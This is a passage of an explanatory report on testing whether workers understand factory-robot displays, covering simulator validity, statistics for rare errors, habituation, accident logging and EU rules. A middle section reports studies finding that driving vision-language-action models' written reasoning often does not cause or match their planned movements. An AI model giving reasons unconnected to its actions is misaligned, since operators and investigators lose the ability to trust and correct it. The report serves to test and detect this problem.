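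Slowing the arm down makes a live test safer but also easier to pass. Suppose the arm normally moves at 1 metre per second and the tester slows it to 0.25 metres per second. A worker half a metre away now has two seconds to react instead of half a second. Someone who steps back after one second passes the test, but at full speed the arm would have hit them. The tester should record when each person starts to move and compare that time with the half second they would have at full speed.

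Dummy loads have a similar drawback. A foam part can't crush anyone, but a participant who can see that it is foam has less reason to keep away. A hollow part painted to look like steel is better, but it is lighter than a real part, so the arm may stop sooner. Engineers therefore have to measure the stopping distance with a real part separately, with nobody nearby.

### How well simulator results transfer

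Driving researchers distinguish two kinds of simulator validity. As *Beyond Basics* explains, a simulator has absolute validity if people's measured behaviour in it does not differ statistically from their behaviour on the road. It has relative validity if a factor such as alcohol has a similar effect in both settings, even though the numbers differ. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* reports that, on the available evidence, driving simulators have only limited absolute validity.

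If the same holds for factory robots, a maker can use a simulator to help choose between two lamp designs, but not to establish what percentage of workers in the aisle will misread the chosen one.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot task on a screen with the same task in real buildings. The researchers asked 28 people to protect computer servers with the help of patrolling robots. Half walked between rooms on a university campus, and half steered a figure through a replica of it. The researchers paused both versions to ask questions about the situation. They could do this in the real building because nothing dangerous happened when people stood still.

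Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the final trial, people in the real building reported a higher workload (70 out of 100) than those at the screen (58). They found the task more physically demanding but less mentally demanding.

The two groups also worked differently. People in the real building mostly stayed in the monitoring room and described the robots as tools, and one compared them to security cameras. People using the simulator patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants. Better situation awareness was associated with better performance only in the simulator. A manufacturer who used a simulator to show that an informative display improves operators' performance could therefore be reporting an effect that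 doesn't occur in a real building.

Earlier comparisons of virtual and real robots, summarised by Dallas and colleagues, had mixed results. In one, people trained in virtual reality to work with construction robots gained better situation awareness than people trained on real ones, apparently because they could experience failures too dangerous to stage. In a search-and-rescue task that was identical in both settings, awareness did not differ. Another experiment found that people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one. This last result matters most for the factory robot, because a test in virtual reality could overstate the distance workers will keep from the arm.

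Virtual tests reproduce only part of the fear people feel near a real robot. *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication* notes that participants in earlier studies found sudden movements by a virtual arm threatening, although it could not touch them. But in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, most participants felt safe with a virtual robot, and this may have affected the trust they reported.

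The best partial remedy is to check the simulator against the factory wherever that is safe. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, make agreement between simulated and real settings a condition for relying on browser-based studies of people who share pick-and-place work with a robot. The maker could ask one group about the real robot behind a fence and another about its virtual copy. If both groups make the same mistakes about as often, the maker has some reason to trust the simulator for scenes that nobody can stage. Relying on it for those scenes is still an extrapolation, because the comparison does not include them.

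### Thirty thousand encounters

To show with 95% confidence that workers mistake a live robot for a safe one in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the employer would need 29,956 independent encounters without a single misreading. This figure comes from the same formula that gave 59 people for a 5% limit. One misreading would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

If people meet the waiting robot 50 times a shift, with two shifts a day and 250 working days a year, that makes 25,000 encounters a year. Collecting enough encounters would take more than 14 months, and somebody would have to establish what the worker believed in each one.

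Even then, the encounters would not be independent, just as one operator's answers in a test are not. If 40 workers account for all 30,000, each has met the robot 750 times. Statisticians use a rough conversion for such repeated observations:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of encounters, m is the number per worker, and ρ measures how alike one worker's encounters are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

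| ρ | Effective number of encounters | Upper limit on the misreading rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 395 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 40 | 7% |

Even a weak resemblance makes the limit about 75 times higher. If the record contains no misreadings, the employer can't use it to estimate ρ, because that requires seeing whether mistakes come from the same people. The cautious choice is to count workers instead of encounters, which gives a limit of 7%. More months of observation will not lower it.

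Most misreadings also leave no trace. If a worker believes the arm is off and walks past it safely, nobody else can see that the worker was mistaken. The robot's log may record a protective stop if the worker comes close enough, but it would record the same stop for someone who understood the lamp and was in a hurry. Workers could therefore misread the robot many times in a year without anyone being injured.

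Employers can't check workers' understanding continuously, but a supervisor could stop one person a shift just after they pass the robot and ask whether the arm could have moved. These checks would reveal an error rate of several per cent, but not a rate of one in 10,000. Near-miss reports and counts of people stepping within reach of a live arm also provide warning signs, though a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to make them.

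Small tests are much better for rejecting a display than for approving it. If six of 20 workers misread the lamp, the maker can be 95% confident that the true misreading rate is above about 14%, and can start redesigning the lamp immediately.

### Workers who no longer look

Test participants know someone is watching them and usually want to do well. Dallas and colleagues paid people partly according to their performance and had them describe their thoughts aloud. Both methods are reasonable in an experiment, but they encourage attention that a worker seven hours into a night shift may not have.

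People also change with experience. One participant in the real building thought they had relied on the robots too much at first and later made more decisions for themselves, all within three 15-minute trials. A factory worker's habits develop over years. With 200 restarts a shift and 220 shifts, the amber lamp precedes a movement 44,000 times a year, almost always without harm to anyone. Workers who see even a tenth of these have good reason to stop noticing the lamp. A first-day test cannot detect this habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence.

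A shortcut is a different problem, because the person taking it may have read the lamp correctly. If walking round the robot takes 30 seconds longer than stepping across its front, a worker who makes the trip 60 times a shift saves half an hour by stepping across. This worker would still get every question right in a transparency test. A clearer display won't help much, but moving the parts rack or the walkway might.

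The employer can retest some of the same people after one month and six months, near both the start and end of a shift, and compare them with newcomers. Watching where people walk on ordinary days shows habits that test questions do not reveal. Workers should know that these checks take place and that they will not be disciplined for wrong answers. Otherwise, they have a reason to hide confusion and avoid reporting near misses.

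Staff turnover makes the original sample out of date even if the robot stays the same. If a third of the workforce leaves each year, about 44% of the people tested are still there after two years. The tests then have to include the replacements for those who left, temporary staff, and people who have moved from a line where amber means something else.

### Explanations that may not be true

Someone can fully understand a false explanation. If the screen says that the robot took the loading-bay route because the main aisle was blocked, a comprehension test shows whether the operator understood that reason, but not whether the blockage had anything to do with the route.

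This has become a practical concern with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and words into movements. Some write out their reasoning before they act, and their makers often present this reasoning as an explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such reasoning in automated driving, warns that when a model reasons and then produces a path, the reasoning did not necessarily cause the path.

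Researchers can test whether a system's stated reason affects its movement by changing the reason and seeing whether the movement changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models and replaced the decision in one model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its planning score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. A model that received neither camera images nor training in written reasoning scored 92.9. The models relied mainly on text about the car's current motion, recent path and route. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the recent path, one model still wrote correct reasons for turning one way but planned a turn the other way in every case they inspected.

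That experiment used models its authors had trained themselves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, examined four models released by others. They rewrote each model's reasoning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path shifted. Because any new wording can disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

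effect of the reason = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

They then compared this effect with how far the path shifted when they blanked the cameras. Changing the meaning of the reasoning had the largest effect in a model called Alpamayo-1.5, at 19% of the camera effect. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to whether there was any text than to what it meant. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler moved their paths by about 16% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning moved them by 3%.

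Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning matched the planned direction. It did in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA on one dataset, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which is no better than a coin toss. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right may still end up to the right. Agreement is also weak evidence that the reasoning caused the path. AutoVLA's reasoning usually matched its path, yet changing the meaning of the reasoning had little effect on the path. The same inputs probably produced both.

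An explanation like that is often correct, but its origin matters because the words can fail to match the movement in an unusual situation, when the operator most needs the explanation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. The four models they tested responded properly in both reasoning and path in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases. One wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The images were synthetic and another AI model judged the responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

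Foutter and colleagues also trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and path consistent. On ordinary German driving scenes, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. They acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent model could compute its movements without using the written reasons.

Written reasoning steers the actions of some robots. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm wrong instructions, which lowered its success rate by 85.8 percentage points. Adding correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of those points. How strongly written reasoning affects a robot's actions therefore has to be measured for each model.

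Another approach is to make the robot's movement match its written plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arm that wrote a correct plan to pick up a can of soup but then grasped the cream cheese. The paper's software generates several possible movements, simulates the outcome of each, and carries out the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. In a factory, the check would be no more reliable than its simulation of the aisle.

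### Changing the cause

Explanations written after the event need a slightly different test, because editing them cannot affect what the robot has already done. The tester instead changes the real cause of the behaviour and checks whether the explanation names it. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) did this in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* with a simulated robot that ran memory exercises and was controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions. They changed one fact about the simulated user, for example by setting attention to zero, and asked why the robot then behaved differently.

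Changing one fact altered the robot's behaviour in 196 of 200 runs. Explanations computed from the control logic included that fact every time. Two language models given the same information named it in 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and the instructions. The smaller model often cited variables that did not exist. Both models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, and a current leading model would probably do better. The computed explanations were also more likely to include the fact because they listed about ten reasons on average and as many as 37, far too many for an operator facing a stopped robot.

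The tester can replay recorded sensor data through the factory robot's control software with nobody near the arm. Suppose the screen shows "main aisle blocked" as the reason for the loading-bay route.

1. Remove the blockage from the data. The robot should now choose the main aisle.
2. Restore the blockage and change something the message leaves out, such as the battery level. The robot should still choose the loading bay.
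3. If the software writes its reason before choosing a route, replace the reason with "main aisle clear", and separately reword the original. Only the replacement should affect the route.

If the robot fails the first step, the explanation may still be partly true. The robot's battery might also have been low and the charger at the loading bay, so that either the stated reason or the low battery was enough to send it there. The tester therefore has to change possible causes together as well as one at a time.

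A robot that passes the first two steps but not the third has given a true reason, though the written words did not affect its choice. That is acceptable for a report to an operator, but not if a supervisor is meant to correct the robot by editing its reasoning.

These replays need no human participants, so a maker can run thousands overnight. For protective stops, a language model should only put the controller's record into words, and the maker can use the replays to check that it does so accurately.

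### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the robot in one place, and even a small change to the robot can make it out of date. Manalu and colleagues tested two Alpamayo models that share an architecture and differ only in their final stage of training. They changed the meaning of the model's reason in three ways. Only one of these changes moved the earlier model's path much, while all three did so in the later model. A supplier might describe such an update as "improved driving", which wouldn't tell the buyer that the explanations now related differently to the movements.

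Yang and colleagues point out that an error in an early stage, such as perception, can spread by altering the inputs to later stages. An update to the robot's scanner software could therefore make the lamp wrong even if the lamp itself had not changed.

Repeating every human test after every update would be slow and expensive, and might tempt employers to put off security fixes. Most updates need only an automatic check that the displays still match the controllers, which software engineers call regression testing. One practitioner interviewed for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, by Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, ran regression tests every night, with some false alarms. Human tests are needed again when a change affects what people see, how long they have to react, or what they have learned to expect.

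| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any software update | Automatic comparison of lamps and screens with the controllers' states |
| New wording, colour, sound or warning time | Comprehension test with people who have not seen the new version |
| Faster arm, longer gripper or heavier parts | Risk assessment, stopping distance and time available to react |
| New aisle layout, lighting or nearby machines with similar lamps | Visibility check and observation of where people walk |
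| New or retrained model that explains or chooses actions | Replays with changed causes |
| Many new workers, or workers with a different first language | Comprehension test with those workers |
| An injury, a near miss or an unexplained rise in protective stops | Whichever test should have revealed the problem |
| A year without any of these | A small test with experienced workers, to look for habituation |

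A component that keeps learning does not fit this scheme, because it has no fixed version. If the route planner learns that one aisle is quieter on Fridays, the robot may start to appear where workers have never encountered it, even though its lamps and code have not changed. The maker can collect what the planner learns and release it in numbered versions that go through the same checks. If the planner must learn during a shift, the employer can limit what it can change, for example by fixing the permitted aisles, the maximum speed and the warning time.

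### What a safety case can claim

Safety engineers could reasonably reply that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, always combines imperfect evidence. To show that a scanner is reliable, they combine tests with an analysis of how its parts fail, records from similar devices and a design that stops the robot when it detects a fault, rather than waiting for 30,000 people to walk in front of it. They could combine simulator results, comprehension tests and observations from the aisle in the same way.

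No single test has to settle the matter, as the reply says, but pieces of evidence support one another only if they have different weaknesses. A simulator study, a comprehension test and a training record all come from people who know they are being assessed, so even together they don't show how a tired worker behaves on a night shift. Covert observation or questions on an ordinary day would add more than a fourth formal test. Engineers also know a good deal about how electronic parts fail and can calculate the effects, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a worker will stop noticing a lamp.

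The safety case can allow for this by making narrow claims and relying on the scanner to protect workers. The figures below are invented, but the 93-person test is the one that allows a single error.

| Subject | Claim that is too broad | Claim the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Workers understand the robot's state | Of 93 workers new to the display, one mistook a live robot for a safe one. With 95% confidence, the rate among similar workers in similar conditions is below 5% |
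| Continued use | Workers will stay aware of the robot | After six months, 38 of 40 experienced workers answered correctly near the end of a shift; the two who did not have had more training |
| Truth of reasons | The robot explains its decisions | In 30,000 varied replays, the stated reason for a stop always matched the controller's record |
| Protection | The lamp keeps people away from the arm | The risk is acceptable even if nobody notices the lamp |

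Tests can support a far stronger claim about whether the displayed reasons are correct than about whether workers understand them, because software can run replays repeatedly, while a new worker can see the display for the first time only once. If the replays are as varied as real stops, 30,000 without a mismatch support an error rate below one in 10,000, but they don't show that anyone understands the reasons.

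The 5% figure from a single afternoon's test does not justify counting the lamp as protection that works 19 times in 20. The alarm guidance for process plants sets a far higher standard for such a claim. The risk assessment should therefore assume no risk reduction from the lamp, though the safety case can present it as an additional measure.

Each claim should also come with the software version, the site, the date, the groups left out of the test, and the changes that would invalidate it. An inspector who finds a new gripper on the robot can then tell which claims no longer hold and ask for them to be tested again.

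## Recording events for accident investigators

A safety case describes what the employer expected before an accident. Afterwards, an investigator has to establish what happened during a few seconds, including who or what was directing the robot. Witnesses can describe where everyone stood but not which controller commanded a movement, so the investigator needs a log.

Investigators can reconstruct who was in control only if the log includes sensor inputs, commands and who or what sent them, mode changes, what the lamps and screens showed, what the motors did, and the software's decisions and the reasons for them. Every record needs a timestamp from the same clock.

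### A log in which the screen was wrong

In this invented case, a remote driver parks the factory robot at cell 4 and hands it back to its software. A technician wants to remove a loose part from the gripper and phones the control room to ask whether the robot is off. The operator looks at the screen and says the robot has stopped. The technician reaches in from the cell side, which the scanner doesn't cover, and the arm bruises the technician's wrist.

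| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:01.0 | Control selector | Desk 2 hands over; mode changes from "remotely driven" to "automatic" |
| 14:06:05.3 | Safety controller | "Waiting"; motor power on |
| 14:06:05.4 | Operator's screen | Displays "STOPPED" |
| 14:06:05.4 | Lamp | Amber, "MAY MOVE" |
| 14:06:31.0 | Cell 4 | Signal: part ready |
| 14:06:31.1 | Task software | Decision: collect part. Reason: signal from cell 4 |
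| 14:06:31.2 | Scanner | Nobody detected |
| 14:06:31.2 | Floor projector | Band of light on; no tone |
| 14:06:34.2 | Arm motors | Arm starts to move |
| 14:06:34.9 | Safety controller | Protective stop: unexpected force on the gripper |

The log shows that the driver had handed over control 33 seconds before the arm moved, and that the software moved it in response to the cell's signal. It also shows that the screen displayed "STOPPED" for 29 seconds while the motors were live and the robot was waiting to move.

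Without the screen's row, the robot would appear to have worked as designed. The lamp was right, the floor light came on three seconds before the movement, and the tone stayed off because the scanner had detected nobody. The operator would remember reading "stopped", but the investigator could not tell whether the screen was wrong or the operator had misread it, looked at another robot's symbol or misremembered. The technician should also have locked out the power, so the report would probably blame the operator and the technician and recommend retraining. Every robot with the same software would keep showing "STOPPED" with its motors live.

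The shared clock matters because the screen changed only a tenth of a second after the safety controller. That order suggests the screen's software translates "waiting" as "stopped", an error a programmer can correct. If the screen's clock were one second slow, its record would show 14:06:04.4. The investigator might then conclude that the screen had frozen before the change, and look for a fault in the network.

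The log should record what the screen displayed rather than the message the robot sent, because the screen may have frozen. The screen can return the text and running number of the message it is displaying, and a sensor can confirm that current is flowing through the lamp, although neither record proves that anyone looked.

### The IEEE 7001 levels for investigators

Winfield and colleagues give the levels for investigators as they stood in July 2021, in a shortened version for robots. They are cumulative.

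| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
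| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 2 would show that the arm moved after the cell's signal. Level 3 would add the decision to collect a part, and level 4 the reason for it. None of the levels covers what a display showed. A camera on the robot might capture the robot's lamp but not a screen in the control room, so the employer should list the display separately in the specification.

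Level 3 posed a practical problem in 2021 because there was no general logging standard for robots. Level 4 needs access to processes inside the control system that a robot's programming interface doesn't normally expose. The employer has to order Level 4 with the robot, since an integrator may be unable to add it later.

### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) could supply the missing standard. It presents a first draft for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The draft covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people, but much of it also suits a factory. The recorder stores sensor readings, the movements specified in software and those the motors made, commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect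 how the robot operates.

Keeping a recorder passive is difficult. The standard recording tools for ROS 2 join the robot's message network as extra participants. According to *ros2probe* (2026), this causes a "probe effect", in which observing the system disturbs it. As the black box draft notes, a "why" button that reads the recorder would also break the one-way rule. The factory robot can avoid this by answering from a separate copy of the log.

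The draft gives each record two times, one from the recorder's clock and one from the robot's, so an investigator can detect a difference between the clocks. It has a field for the robot's text replies but no dedicated field for a lamp or a mode display, which a manufacturer would have to record in the field reserved for manufacturers' own use. Apart from the times and some housekeeping data, every field in a robot's operating record is optional. A recorder could therefore follow the draft and contain almost nothing useful, so a purchase contract has to list the fields required.

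By default, the recorder samples motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. In the invented accident, the protective stop came 0.7 seconds after the arm first moved, so both events could fall between two samples. The factory robot should record every change of state, command or display, and sample its motors many times a second.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest records. If it holds 100,000 records and writes one every two seconds, it keeps about the last 56 hours. A robot left switched on after an accident on Friday afternoon would erase the evidence by Monday morning. A protective stop caused by contact should therefore lock the surrounding records automatically.

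The draft also protects each record with a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so someone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. Where the maker and the employer may each want to blame the other, a digital signature and a copy held elsewhere are safer.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says a black box would let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for software that follows explicit rules. But if a language model writes the reasons, the black box may accurately record a reason that had no effect on the robot's movement.

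### A staged accident in Bristol

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers to try out the black box in an investigation. One volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered frame that helps to lift loads. In the story, Paul scuffles with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul keeps working without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. Two investigators who didn't know the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone involved and read the log, which held 12 values for each second.

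The investigators established with high confidence that the frame had lost power while Paul was lifting the box, because every value in the log fell to zero. The organisers had indeed cut the power. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the recorder, so the investigators had little confidence that Paul had not pushed him.

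Winfield and colleagues recommend that the robot regularly record a "heartbeat" to show that it is powered up and working, because zeros in the log could equally come from a power failure or a broken recorder. This recommendation is sounder than their claim that the zeros in this case are unambiguous evidence of a power failure. Paul's report that the frame stopped responding supported the log, but an unconscious or dead worker could not have given one. On the factory robot, each controller and screen should send its own heartbeat.

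The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot values over time or replay them. Level 5 of IEEE 7001 calls for such a tool, but the employer left it out of the factory robot's specification, reasoning that investigators could use their own. One staged accident with two investigators is weak evidence, but the tool costs little compared with a robot, and the employer should probably now require it.

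In hindsight, the investigators would have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. After the accident at cell 4, an investigator could first ask the operator what the screen showed, then read the log and interview the operator again.

The same research project studied witnesses separately. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, people played the neighbour of Rose, a woman in supported housing, in online interviews. In the scenario, the neighbour found Rose on the floor with bruised legs while her care robot moved backwards and forwards beside her. The robot had raised no alarm and seemed to have no internet connection. A witness can report all of this without knowing whether the robot knocked Rose over or bumped into her after she fell. A log of the robot's movements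 and touch sensor readings might show which happened.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains recording duties, but they serve a narrower purpose than accident investigation.

| What the machine must record | Which machines | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in safety-critical software, its settings, or hardware that gives access to it | All, where relevant | No separate period |
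| A tracing log of data about interventions, and of versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

The five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to show, when a national authority makes a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The regulation does not give an injured worker, a safety representative or the employer's own investigator any right to them. One year is also short, because a dispute over an injury can begin after that.

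If the factory robot has fixed rules and an ordinary laser scanner, the one-year duty doesn't apply. The tracing log would help an investigator find out whether someone changed the safety software before the accident. It probably wouldn't show that desk 2 handed over control, because the regulation seems to use "intervention" to mean tampering and modification rather than everyday driving. These duties don't cover what the operator's screen displayed. An employer who wants the log from cell 4 has to order it as a separate record, with accident investigation as its stated purpose.

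### The draft standards on logging

The Commission's delegated acts on high-risk AI in machinery must also reflect the AI Act's rules on logs. The European draft that covers these rules, prEN 18229-1, was published in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It contains logging requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as a new user or environment. A handover from desk 2 to the software seems to fit this scheme, although the draft is not specific to robots.

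Makers must use risk management to identify which events to log, and must keep reassessing that choice. The contents list of the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes levels of traceability, events that help to analyse hazardous situations, signs of a substantial modification, and clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy. The factory robot's maker could use these headings to check that the risk assessment leads to a list of events to log, and that the list includes the display.

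The draft entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. Its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. Its annex on legal requirements covers the AI Act but not the Machinery Regulation, so a machine maker would depend on the temporary arrangement linking the two laws even after publication.

The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as its connection to the law. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. An information model could help an investigator combine logs from the robot,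 the cell and the control room.

The draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. By June 2026 it had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. StandICT.eu lists it at that stage, but the project page for the German version, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already dates the international text 2026. A buyer should check the standard's status in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract.

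### Surveillance, secrecy and storage

A log that shows who was in control also shows how people work. An employer could use it to count how often each remote driver brakes or how long a worker stands near the robot. The black box draft has fields for camera images and sound, and the sound recordings could include private conversations.

The nextVac vacuum cleaner shows how hard it is to avoid recording personal data. Its specification requires level 3 for investigators and a log with no personal data. But the levels are cumulative, and level 1 requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, which in a hospital include patients. The maker might meet both requirements by recording distance readings that show people only as outlines.

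The factory robot can record "desk 2" instead of a name, while the employer keeps the rota separately and opens it only for an investigation. The robot can hold camera images in a short loop and save them only after a contact or near miss. The employer and the workers' representatives should agree in writing that nobody will use the log to judge performance.

Workers also have reasons to want the log. Social Europe gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes in time, but without a log, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, and suspicion may fall on the driver. The agreement should give the safety representative a sealed copy of the records soon after any incident, so that the employer doesn't hold the only evidence.

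Makers may reasonably object that detailed logs reveal trade secrets about the internal workings of a route planner, but an independent expert can examine those in confidence. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the mode, the commands, the display or the stated reason for a stop, since people near the robot were entitled to most of this information at the time. The black box draft lets the maker or operator choose the numeric codes for decisions, so a contract should also require the key to those codes, without which the employer may be unable to read its own log.

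Storage costs depend mainly on images. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research sensor unit whose cameras, laser scanners and other sensors produce about 25 gigabytes in ten minutes, or 1.2 terabytes in an eight-hour shift. A log with ten 200-byte records a second takes 58 megabytes a shift. With two shifts a day and 250 working days, a year of that log takes about as much space as 12 minutes of the full recording. The employer can therefore keep the event log for years and save raw sensor data only around incidents.

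### Learning from near misses

The same log can provide evidence that pre-use tests cannot, because it records experienced workers beside a live arm in unstaged situations. The robot can save the 30 seconds before and 10 seconds after each protective stop caused by a person near the waiting arm. A safety representative then asks that person what they thought the robot was about to do, during the same shift as the stop.

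Suppose the robot saves 60 such events in six months.

| Finding from the log and the interview | Events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp or screen disagreed with the safety controller | 4 | Correct the software |
| The display was right, but the worker thought the arm was off | 11 | Change the signal or the training |
| The worker understood the display and took a shortcut | 38 | Move the parts rack or the walkway |
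| The worker had not noticed the robot or could not remember | 7 | Check visibility, noise and workload |

A comprehension test could have predicted some of the 11 misreadings but none of the 38 shortcuts. The four display errors might all have followed a handover from remote driving while the network was busy, a combination no tester had thought to try. Without a record of the display, the investigator would have had to put those four events in another row.

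These numbers don't give the rate of misreading, because workers who misread the lamp and kept their distance left no record. Recordings triggered by the scanner also leave out anyone it failed to detect. The robot should therefore also save data after any unexpected force on the arm, and workers should have a button to mark an event the robot missed.

Near misses can also affect the law on a whole type of machine. According to a European Parliament summary, the information used to decide which categories of machinery need stricter assessment includes known accidents and serious "close calls". The maker can also make the four handovers that produced a wrong display a permanent part of its tests, by replaying their saved sensor data through each new version of the robot's software.
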